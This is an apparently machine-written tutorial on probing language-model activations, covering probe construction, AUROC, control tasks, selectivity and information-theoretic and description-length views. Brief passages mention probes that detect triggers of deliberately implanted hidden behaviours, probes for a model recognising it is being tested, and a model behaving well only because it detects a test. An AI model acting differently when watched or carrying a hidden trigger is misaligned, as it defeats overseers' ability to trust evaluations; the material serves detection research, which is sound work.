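# Probing language model activations: what probes can be shown to read

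## What is a probe, and what might its score mean?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing that text. The property can be grammatical (is this word a noun?), factual (is this statement true?) or situational (is this prompt a test?). Researchers train the probe on recorded activations and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They use probes partly because a model's written answers are incomplete evidence about what goes on inside it, and partly because a probe takes very little computation to run once the model has processed the text. Much of the dispute about probing is over what conclusions a good score supports.

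### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then swaps each number for a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Keller and Eisenmann write that the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

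Both parts add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. Its value at one token position and one layer is an activation, a vector that in most current models has thousands of components. Because the stream is a sum, what an early layer adds can remain until the end even if no later layer uses it. The model converts the activation after the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

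Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights to better predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, human raters label outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developer wants, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs. Developers also use reinforcement learning to get models to write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, compares seven checkpoints from the first stage of OLMo 3's pretraining with the released base model, which went through two more stages.

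### Making a probe

Suppose a shop wants a probe that picks out complaints among the messages to its chatbot. Someone first labels a set of messages, 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. The probe learns what to detect only from these labels. If the messages labeled as complaints also tend to be longer or angrier, or to use the word "refund" a lot, the probe can learn to detect any of those features.

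Researchers must next choose a layer and a token position to probe. Many studies try several layers because, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, nobody knows the best one for a concept in advance. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) stored activations from every third layer, starting with the sixth. The last token is a common choice of position because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

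The last token can still be the wrong choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models and took the activation at the full stop. Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" sat together whether true or false. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models. The last token worked in five of them. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe was near chance at that position in all but the first few layers, so the study also reports a score averaged over all the prompt's tokens. In a long prompt, however, averaging dilutes a single harmful sentence with everything around it.

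With layer and position settled, the researcher runs the model over every message, records one vector $x$ for each, and fits the probe. A logistic probe turns the vector into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w \cdot x$ multiplies each component of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the following quantity as small as possible, in the form that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives it:

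$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights trained on only a few hundred examples can fit the quirks of individual messages.

A difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation at all. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, and the score of a new activation is its product with that direction:

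$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad s(x) = \theta \cdot x.$$

Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means for finding a concept's direction. They argue that if another feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the overlap, which improves classification but makes the direction a less accurate representation of truth. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate two classes better when something other than their averages distinguishes them. For classification alone, the choice often makes little difference. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions in four models and found small gaps everywhere except in one style of writing, where the difference of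 means did better in all four.

Finally, the researcher scores the probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the split. The study of malice just mentioned, whose texts describe a set of events, grouped them by event so that its probes were scored only on events absent from the fitting data. A researcher who also uses scores to choose the layer or a decision threshold needs a third, separate set. Otherwise, the reported score is just the best of the many that were tried. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on catching requests for help with cyberattacks, uses three sets with no prompt in common. Tyagi and Heimersheim deliberately omit the third set, because someone with three confirmed cases of a model misbehaving cannot spare one for tuning.

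### A worked example

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

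Take invented activations with only two components. Three complaints and three other messages serve for fitting, and four more are held out.

| Message | Activation | Score along (3, 1) | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, complaint | (3, 1) | 10 | 5 |
| Fitting, complaint | (4, 3) | 15 | 5 |
| Fitting, complaint | (5, 2) | 17 | 8 |
| Fitting, other | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Fitting, other | (2, 0) | 6 | 4 |
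| Fitting, other | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Held out, complaint | (3, 2) | 11 | 4 |
| Held out, complaint | (2, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Held out, other | (2, 4) | 10 | 0 |
| Held out, other | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

The complaints used for fitting average (4, 2) and the other messages average (1, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 1). The first held-out message, at (3, 2), scores 3·3 + 1·2 = 11. The point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 9. Since 11 is more than 9, the probe correctly labels the message a complaint.

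The four held-out messages make four pairs of a complaint and a non-complaint. The complaint at 11 outscores both non-complaints, and the complaint at 8 outscores the non-complaint at 4 but not the one at 10. The complaint scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold at 9, however, the probe labels only two of the four messages correctly. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the messages, so a probe can have a respectable AUROC and still classify no better than chance at a given threshold.

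The last column belongs to another direction, (2, −1), which also separates the six fitting examples perfectly. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 1) and (2, −1) it is 5/(√10·√5), about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The second direction ranks every pair of held-out messages correctly, but the six fitting examples gave no reason to prefer it. With thousands of components instead of two, there is far more room for directions to fit the same examples equally well and still differ on held-out messages.

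### Where the method came from

The name "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

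The form of the information about the image improves from layer to layer, but the amount cannot increase. This limit follows from the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ holds at most as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but a person would need the picture to recognize the danger in time to run.

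*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the idea in language research back to at least 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors. Between 2017 and 2019, many researchers tested whether classifiers could predict sentence length, tense, parts of speech or syntax from sentence vectors and from the hidden states of translation systems and early language models. Very often they could, though both the results and the models are now dated.

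Researchers have since turned to probing for properties related to safety. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on models that had deliberately been given a hidden behaviour. The probe was a direction, computed as the difference between the mean activations for yes and no answers to simple questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Barez and colleagues report that it identified the inputs that triggered the behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. By January 2026, Gemini, a commercial product, was using probes to detect misuse, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed those probes. Their best probes did about as well as a language model asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that probes fitted on short prompts fail on long ones, so a held-out score only shows how well a probe works on texts like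 those it was tested on.

### Five claims behind one number

"The model represents complaints," the natural interpretation of a high score, combines at least five claims that each need their own test.

1. Complaints are decodable from the activations: a stated kind of probe predicts the label on messages it has not met. This is the claim closest to the number itself. It still calls for a check that the probe is not just memorising, and control tasks, which use random labels, are one such check. A low score proves little in the other direction, since the layer, the position or the kind of probe may be at fault.

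2. The model computed the property and did not merely copy it from the text. If nearly every complaint contains the word "refund", an activation that records only the presence of that word will do for the probe, and so would a program that searches for it. The comparison to make is with a text baseline, a simple classifier that sees only the surface of the message.

3. The score tracks the intended concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a two-line argument for why accuracy cannot settle this. Let $T$ be 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, let $N$ be 1 for an angry message and 0 otherwise (the labels are this example's), and compare the scores $T$ and $T + 0.5N$. The second gives complaints 1 or 1.5 and everything else 0 or 0.5. Both rank every complaint above every non-complaint, so both have an AUROC of 1 on any set of messages whatever, yet only the second moves when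 a message gets angrier and its status as a complaint stays put. The test is to change the anger alone and watch the score.

4. The model uses the property. The residual stream can carry leftovers that no later layer touches, and a probe will find them just as happily. Besides, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses, many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy does not show which of these, if any, the model relies on. Finding out means intervening: changing the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

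5. Another model, or a later checkpoint of this one, has the same representation. Imagine a second model whose activations match those in the table except that the first component has its sign reversed. A probe fitted afresh gets the same perfect score on the six fitting examples. The old direction, (3, 1), now ranks every one of those complaints below every other message, an AUROC of 0. Equal scores from two separately fitted probes therefore show that both models make the property decodable, and leave open whether they do so in the same way. To learn that, one has to carry the old probe over unchanged, or compare the representations directly.

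How many of these are needed depends on the purpose. A misuse filter can work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. But to argue that a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, someone must show that the probe responds to tests rather than to, say, exam-like formatting, and that the model's behavior depends on what the probe detects. The argument can still hold if the probe reads a copied cue, as long as the model acts on that cue.

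## Does the accuracy come from the representation or from the probe?

Because a probe learns from labels, a good score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the activations contain. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to classify a camera's photographs, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images. The post also describes a toy language with three parts of speech and a model that doesn't distinguish all three. If the activations contained nothing else, a probe would confuse the parts of speech that the model doesn't distinguish, and the researcher would see what the model lacks. But real activations also contain the word's identity. A probe that can read it will memorise each word's part of speech and score well even on the distinction the model doesn't make.

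A probe can still score well on held-out sentences by using what it memorised about individual words, because those sentences consist mostly of words from the training data.

### Random labels that stay with the word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the paper behind the post, measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on a task that only memorising can solve. For each distinct word $v$ they draw a label $C(v)$ at random from the labels of the real task. Every occurrence of the word keeps that label, whatever the sentence:

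$$y_i^{\text{control}} = C(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th word. Suppose the task is part-of-speech tagging and "refund" draws "adverb". It then counts as an adverb in "I want a refund", where it is really a noun, and in "please refund me", where it is a verb. Hewitt and Liang draw the labels roughly as often as the real tags occur, so that the control is not harder or easier merely because its labels are spread differently.

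These labels were drawn after pretraining, so the model cannot have learned them. No rule connects them either, so knowing that "refund" is labeled an adverb doesn't help predict the label for "invoice". The probe has to identify the word from its activation and output the label it memorized for that word. It can only guess the labels of words that don't appear in the training sentences. If a share $s$ of the held-out words also occurs in training, and a guess is right with probability $c$, the best possible control accuracy is $s + (1-s)c$.

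Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In an invented example, two probes tag 1,000 held-out words with one of ten equally common tags. The training sentences contain 950 of these words, so the ceiling on the control task, which uses random labels, is 950 + 50 × 0.1 = 955 correct. A linear probe gets 940 real tags and 600 random labels right, and a multi-layer probe gets 955 and 905. The multi-layer probe is more accurate, at 95.5% against 94.0%, but its selectivity is only 5.0 points against 34.0. Its 15 extra correct tags may come from information that a linear probe cannot extract, or from memorization, since a probe that can memorize so many random labels can easily memorize that "refund" is usually a noun.

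The ceiling also makes selectivity depend on the choice of text. If only 700 of the 1,000 words had occurred in training, no probe could exceed 73% on the control task. The multi-layer probe's selectivity would then be at least 22.5 points, even with no change in its accuracy on real tags.

Some tasks have no fixed list of labels to draw from. In dependency parsing, each word except the root attaches to another word in the sentence, its parent. In "The customer wants a refund", both "customer" and "refund" attach to "wants". The label is a position in the sentence, so the number of possible labels varies with the sentence's length. Hewitt and Liang therefore choose at random, with equal probability, whether each distinct word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. If "refund" is assigned to the first word, its parent is "The" in the sentence above and "please" in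 "please refund me".

### Large probes on a small model

Hewitt and Liang tried their controls on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. The figures are out of date for current models, but they are still the clearest demonstration of what the control can reveal. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists have annotated for grammar. The part-of-speech task used 45 tags. To predict parent words, they used a bilinear probe instead of the linear one. It scores each candidate parent by combining the vectors of the two words through a matrix of weights.

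The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer. "Constrained" means that the probe for tags has a hidden layer of 10 units and the probe for parents is trained with a penalty on large weights.

| Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Parents | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
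| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| One hidden layer, constrained | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

For tags, adding a hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6, so the larger probe seems to add little there except memorization. For parents, the multi-layer probes are right on three to five percentage points more words than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. The probe with negative selectivity in that column still finds the right parent for 92.3% of words, so the negative score does not mean that ELMo lacks syntax. The score is negative because the random task has only three behaviours to choose from, which makes it easier for that probe than finding parents.

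Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random components during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it didn't help the multi-layer taggers. At a rate of 0.4, their selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1 with one hidden layer and 3.4 with two. Dropout did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity, from 6.6 to 16.7. A penalty on large weights also raised selectivity, but only at particular strengths, which a researcher would not know without running the control.

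The larger probe also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe itself combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was part of a name.

Researchers usually restrain a probe to narrow the gap between its training and held-out scores, but that doesn't help against this kind of memorising, which produces little or no gap. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how easily this memorising can be confused with ordinary overfitting. Of its 1,272 multi-layer probes, 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten almost every time on the training examples, but 426 of those did so less than a tenth of the time on held-out ones. The paper describes this as exactly what control tasks were designed to detect, but the held-out scores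 were enough to detect it. Control tasks are needed when a probe passes the held-out test because it was trained on the same words.

### Which layer knows more?

Several earlier studies had found that probes read part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scores 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. On the random labels, the same probe scores 71.2% and 65.2%, so its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). A word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so better access to it could account for the first layer's entire 0.6-point lead.

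Hewitt and Liang write that all their probes agree on this, for parents as well as tags, but in their figures the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2). The blog post draws a more cautious conclusion than the paper, saying that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents part of speech better.

### The objection from random models

The case for control tasks rests on the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) came to doubt this in *Probing via Prompting* after two checks gave opposite answers. Instead of a separate probe, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, then predicted a symbol standing for the tag. To see how much of the tagging the prefix could do alone, they randomly reset GPT-2's weights and repeated the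 training.

| Method | GPT-2: tags | GPT-2: random labels | Selectivity | Reset model: tags | Reset model: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the reset model, the prefix barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, so by that test it learns the least on its own. But it is the worst of the three methods on the control task, with the highest accuracy on random labels and the lowest selectivity. The last column explains why the two tests disagree. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, resetting the model would not have changed it. Control accuracy fell for every method, and fell sharply for the prefix, so it also depends on the model.

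The objection is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on the same fact, since the same kind of probe scored differently on the same random labels when the layer changed. A control score depends both on how easily the probe can tell words apart from their activations and on how many arbitrary labels it can attach to them. Randomising a model can even raise the score. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo with an untrained recurrent layer on top of its trained word vectors, and their linear probe's control accuracy on that layer works out at 75.7%, higher than on either trained layer.

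So a selectivity of 26 points does not mean that 26 points of accuracy came from the representation. Selectivities from different studies also can't be compared directly. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) reports 96% accuracy on tags and 63% on random labels for a multi-layer probe on RoBERTa, a transformer. That selectivity of 33 is much higher than the 4.5 for ELMo, but the study used 17 tags instead of 45 and a different treebank, and it stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real one had taken. Any of these differences could affect the selectivity.

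Control scores are still useful for comparing probes on the same activations, text and labels. These probes all have the same information about word identity, so a higher control score indicates a greater ability to memorise. If two probes are equally accurate on the real task, the one with the lower control score gives better evidence about the model. When selectivity differs between layers, word identity may explain a difference in accuracy between them.

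High selectivity does not show that the model has identified a word's role in its sentence, because real tags are more regular than random ones. For example, nearly all words ending in "-ness" are nouns, and their activations may well resemble one another. A probe too small to memorise arbitrary labels could use that resemblance to tag them all as nouns.

### Fitting the control to the shortcut

A probe can memorise patterns other than individual words, so the control should assign random labels according to whatever structure the probe could memorise. Sometimes it is enough to label groups of words instead of single words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probes two Pythia models for statistics such as the probability of a word given the previous one. Its control assigns a random value to each pair of words,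 or to each sequence of three when the statistic involves three.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to deal with a shortcut that did not involve words. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, and recorded an activation at every token. They then copied each activation into the last position of a second run, where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labeled the activation 1 if the second run produced the right answer and 0 otherwise. Their probe predicts this label from the activation alone, and they scored it on questions left out of its training.

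Activations from early in a reasoning chain produce the right answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating an activation's position in the chain, without reading anything about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. The origin control assigns each token position one random label, the same in every chain, so a probe can score well only by recovering the position. The within-position control randomly shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but makes it random which questions are labeled as successes.

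On LLaMA the real probes average an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. The figures for Qwen are 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The origin control shows that a probe can, to some extent, learn arbitrary labels for positions. The within-position control shows that the real differences in success rate between positions give an AUROC of only 0.552 on LLaMA, so position explains little of the real probes' 0.836.

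Selectivity against the within-position control is positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but the margin is small in one case. On a causal judgement task, Qwen's probe has an AUROC of 0.524, which is 0.042 above this control but 0.021 below the origin control. The within-position control also accounts only for shortcuts based on position. Some questions are presumably easier than others, so many activations from their chains lead to the right answer. A probe that had learned to recognise easy questions would score well above both controls.

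In other tasks, the labels within a sequence depend on one another, so a control has to keep them together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to follow a running state, such as that of a string of nested brackets. Its control moves each sequence's series of labels intact to a different sequence. On the bracket task, the real probes reach an accuracy of 1.000, while the control probes' average accuracies lie between 0.2415 and 0.2432, about the same as the 0.2423 that position alone gives.

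A researcher can also prevent the probe from memorising words instead of measuring how much it does so. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a character occurs in a word, tests only on words absent from the training data and argues that control tasks therefore do not apply to it. Hewitt and Liang's ceiling supports this, since with no shared words $s$ is 0 and no probe can beat guessing on the control task. But the paper overstates its case when it calls memorisation "structurally impossible", because new words can contain fragments of the training words, and a probe could still learn a typical count for each fragment.

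### What random labels cannot catch

Many studies use a simpler control that shuffles the labels example by example. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used it on a three-way classification in 13 models. Accuracy with the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, it was between 0.326 and 0.341 for every model, about the same as guessing.

This control reveals almost nothing about how much a probe can memorise. Labels shuffled in this way do not carry over from one example to another, so even a probe that has memorised its entire training set can only guess on new examples. The control can, however, detect faults in the experiment. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels, to check that the held-out score does not come from the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure alone. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds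 that a pipeline which beats its baseline on random labels has a leak, usually in how it rescales the activations or splits the data.

Neither shuffling the labels nor giving words random labels can reveal a confound, a second property that tends to accompany the one of interest. Suppose that 90% of complaints to the shop's chatbot are angry, and 10% of other messages are. A probe that reads only anger has an AUROC of 0.90. In 81% of the pairs of a complaint and a non-complaint, the complaint is angry and the other message is calm. In another 18% the two tie, which counts half. When the labels are shuffled, neither anger nor anything else predicts them, so the control falls to 0.5 and the probe's selectivity is 0.40. A probe that detects complaints themselves and also scores 0.90 has the same selectivity. Shuffling breaks the label's link to both anger and complaints, so the control cannot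 show which of them the real probe was using. Replacing the fitted direction with a random one, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does, has the same limitation.

Braun describes probes that researchers trained on texts from before and after a model's cutoff date to find out whether the model had seen certain texts in training. The two sets differ in topic and style, and Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart. A probe could rely on the same differences and fall to chance on random labels, as it should, without detecting any memorised text. Braun therefore requires the strongest text baseline that can be built, as well as the random labels.

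Shuffling labels can test for a confound if the shuffle preserves the confound's correlation with the label, as the within-position control does for position. For the shop, this means sorting the messages into angry and calm and shuffling labels only within each group. A control probe can then reach 0.90 by detecting anger alone, so a probe trained on the real labels must score above 0.90 to give evidence that it detects anything more. This test only works if someone already suspects anger and labels every message for it.

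## How do the probe's size and its training data change the answer?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour small probes, since their large ones memorised far more random labels and gained almost no accuracy on real tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) instead recommends the most accurate probe available, however complex. They disagree because a probe can be meant to measure either how much information about a property the activations contain or how easily a probe can extract it.

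### The case for the strongest probe

The entropy $H(T)$ of a label $T$ is the average number of bits it takes to record it. If half the messages to the shop's chatbot are complaints, that is 1 bit per message. $H(T \mid R)$ is the number of bits still needed by someone who knows the activation $R$ and makes the best possible use of it. The difference between the two is the mutual information, and a probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

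$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H_q$ is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. No probe can predict the label better than $R$ allows, so $H_q$ is never below $H(T \mid R)$. Suppose a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits per new message and a larger probe has 0.3. The linear probe's result then shows that the activations contain at least 0.6 bits of information about complaints, and the larger probe's shows at least 0.7. Both bounds are correct, but the larger probe's is closer to the true amount.

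On this view, a probe can legitimately memorise "refund" as a noun, because the activation identifies the word and the word's identity is information about its tag. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see a false dichotomy in Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

The same paper uses the data processing inequality for a separate and more awkward conclusion. A model computes its activations from the sentence $S$, so they cannot tell more about the tags than the sentence does:

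$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain when activations are vectors of real numbers, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The full set of activations then contains exactly as much information as the sentence. The same is true of any untrained network that gives different sentences different activations, so mutual information doesn't measure anything the model has done to the text. Pimentel and colleagues concede that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all" and add that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

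Their experiments compare BERT, a 2018 language model, with a control that replaces each activation with a vector for the word without its context. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated information was higher than the control's in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They conclude that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself. Still, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as the control, because the control can be computed from them. When BERT's estimate is lower, it is because BERT's probe falls further short of the best possible probe than the control's does.

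### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues ask for. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure the coded messages reveal the enemy's plans completely, since anyone with unlimited computing power could break the code. Someone who can't break it learns nothing. So they fix a class $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes, and ask how well the best member of the class can do:

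$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means the predictor gets no input and can only go by how common each label is. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the ordinary mutual information and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. With a smaller class, decoding a message can raise the usable information about the plans from almost nothing to a lot.

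Processing can make existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, explaining that the inequality still holds because processing creates no new information.

Four messages to the shop show what this means for a probe.

| Message | Names a fault | Contains "not" | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
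| The parcel arrived | 0 | 0 | no |
| The parcel did not arrive | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The zip broke | 1 | 0 | yes |
| The zip did not break | 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose these four cases are equally common and an early layer records only the two middle columns. Every linear score then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and linear probes can use 0 bits of information. If a later layer adds a component that is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present, a linear probe can read the whole bit. A probe with a hidden layer can get the whole bit from either layer because it combines the two features itself, so its score would not show that the model combined them between the layers.

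This is the main reason to prefer a simple probe, but a simple probe's failures are still uninformative. The linear probe scores zero at the early layer, but the model may still have the information there, because the model's next layers are nonlinear and could use the two features just as the larger probe does.

In a direct reply to Pimentel and colleagues, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) argues that the question of whether a score reflects the representation or the probe is also valid in information theory. The paper finds that selectivity and the gain over Pimentel and colleagues' control are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe, since their errors differ only in irrelevant terms. In its experiments, the two criteria mostly picked the same probes. So the two camps disagree more about what a probe's raw score means than about how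 to use a control.

### Counting the bits it takes to learn

A researcher can also measure ease of extraction without settling on a small probe in advance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits that one person needs to send the labels to another. Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. They agree on the kind of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. The version called the online code then works like this:

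1. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

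$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

A probe that learns from few examples can encode the labels in all the later blocks with few bits. If it needs most of the data before it predicts well, it has already used many bits on the earlier blocks.

In an invented example, the shop has 80 messages and two sets of labels. One set marks which messages are complaints, and the other gives each regular customer a random label that applies to all of that customer's messages. For simplicity, the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

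| Labels Bob has | Labels sent next | Complaints: probability | Complaints: bits | Random labels: probability | Random labels: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | 80 | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

By the last block the two probes predict equally well, because the second has been trained on every customer by then. But the code for the random labels is still about twice as long.

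Voita and Titov used the 45 tags, the random labels and the ELMo model from Hewitt and Liang's study. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a design that had low selectivity in that study. Accuracy is in per cent, and online code length is in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: tags | Accuracy: random labels | Code: tags | Code: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
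| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

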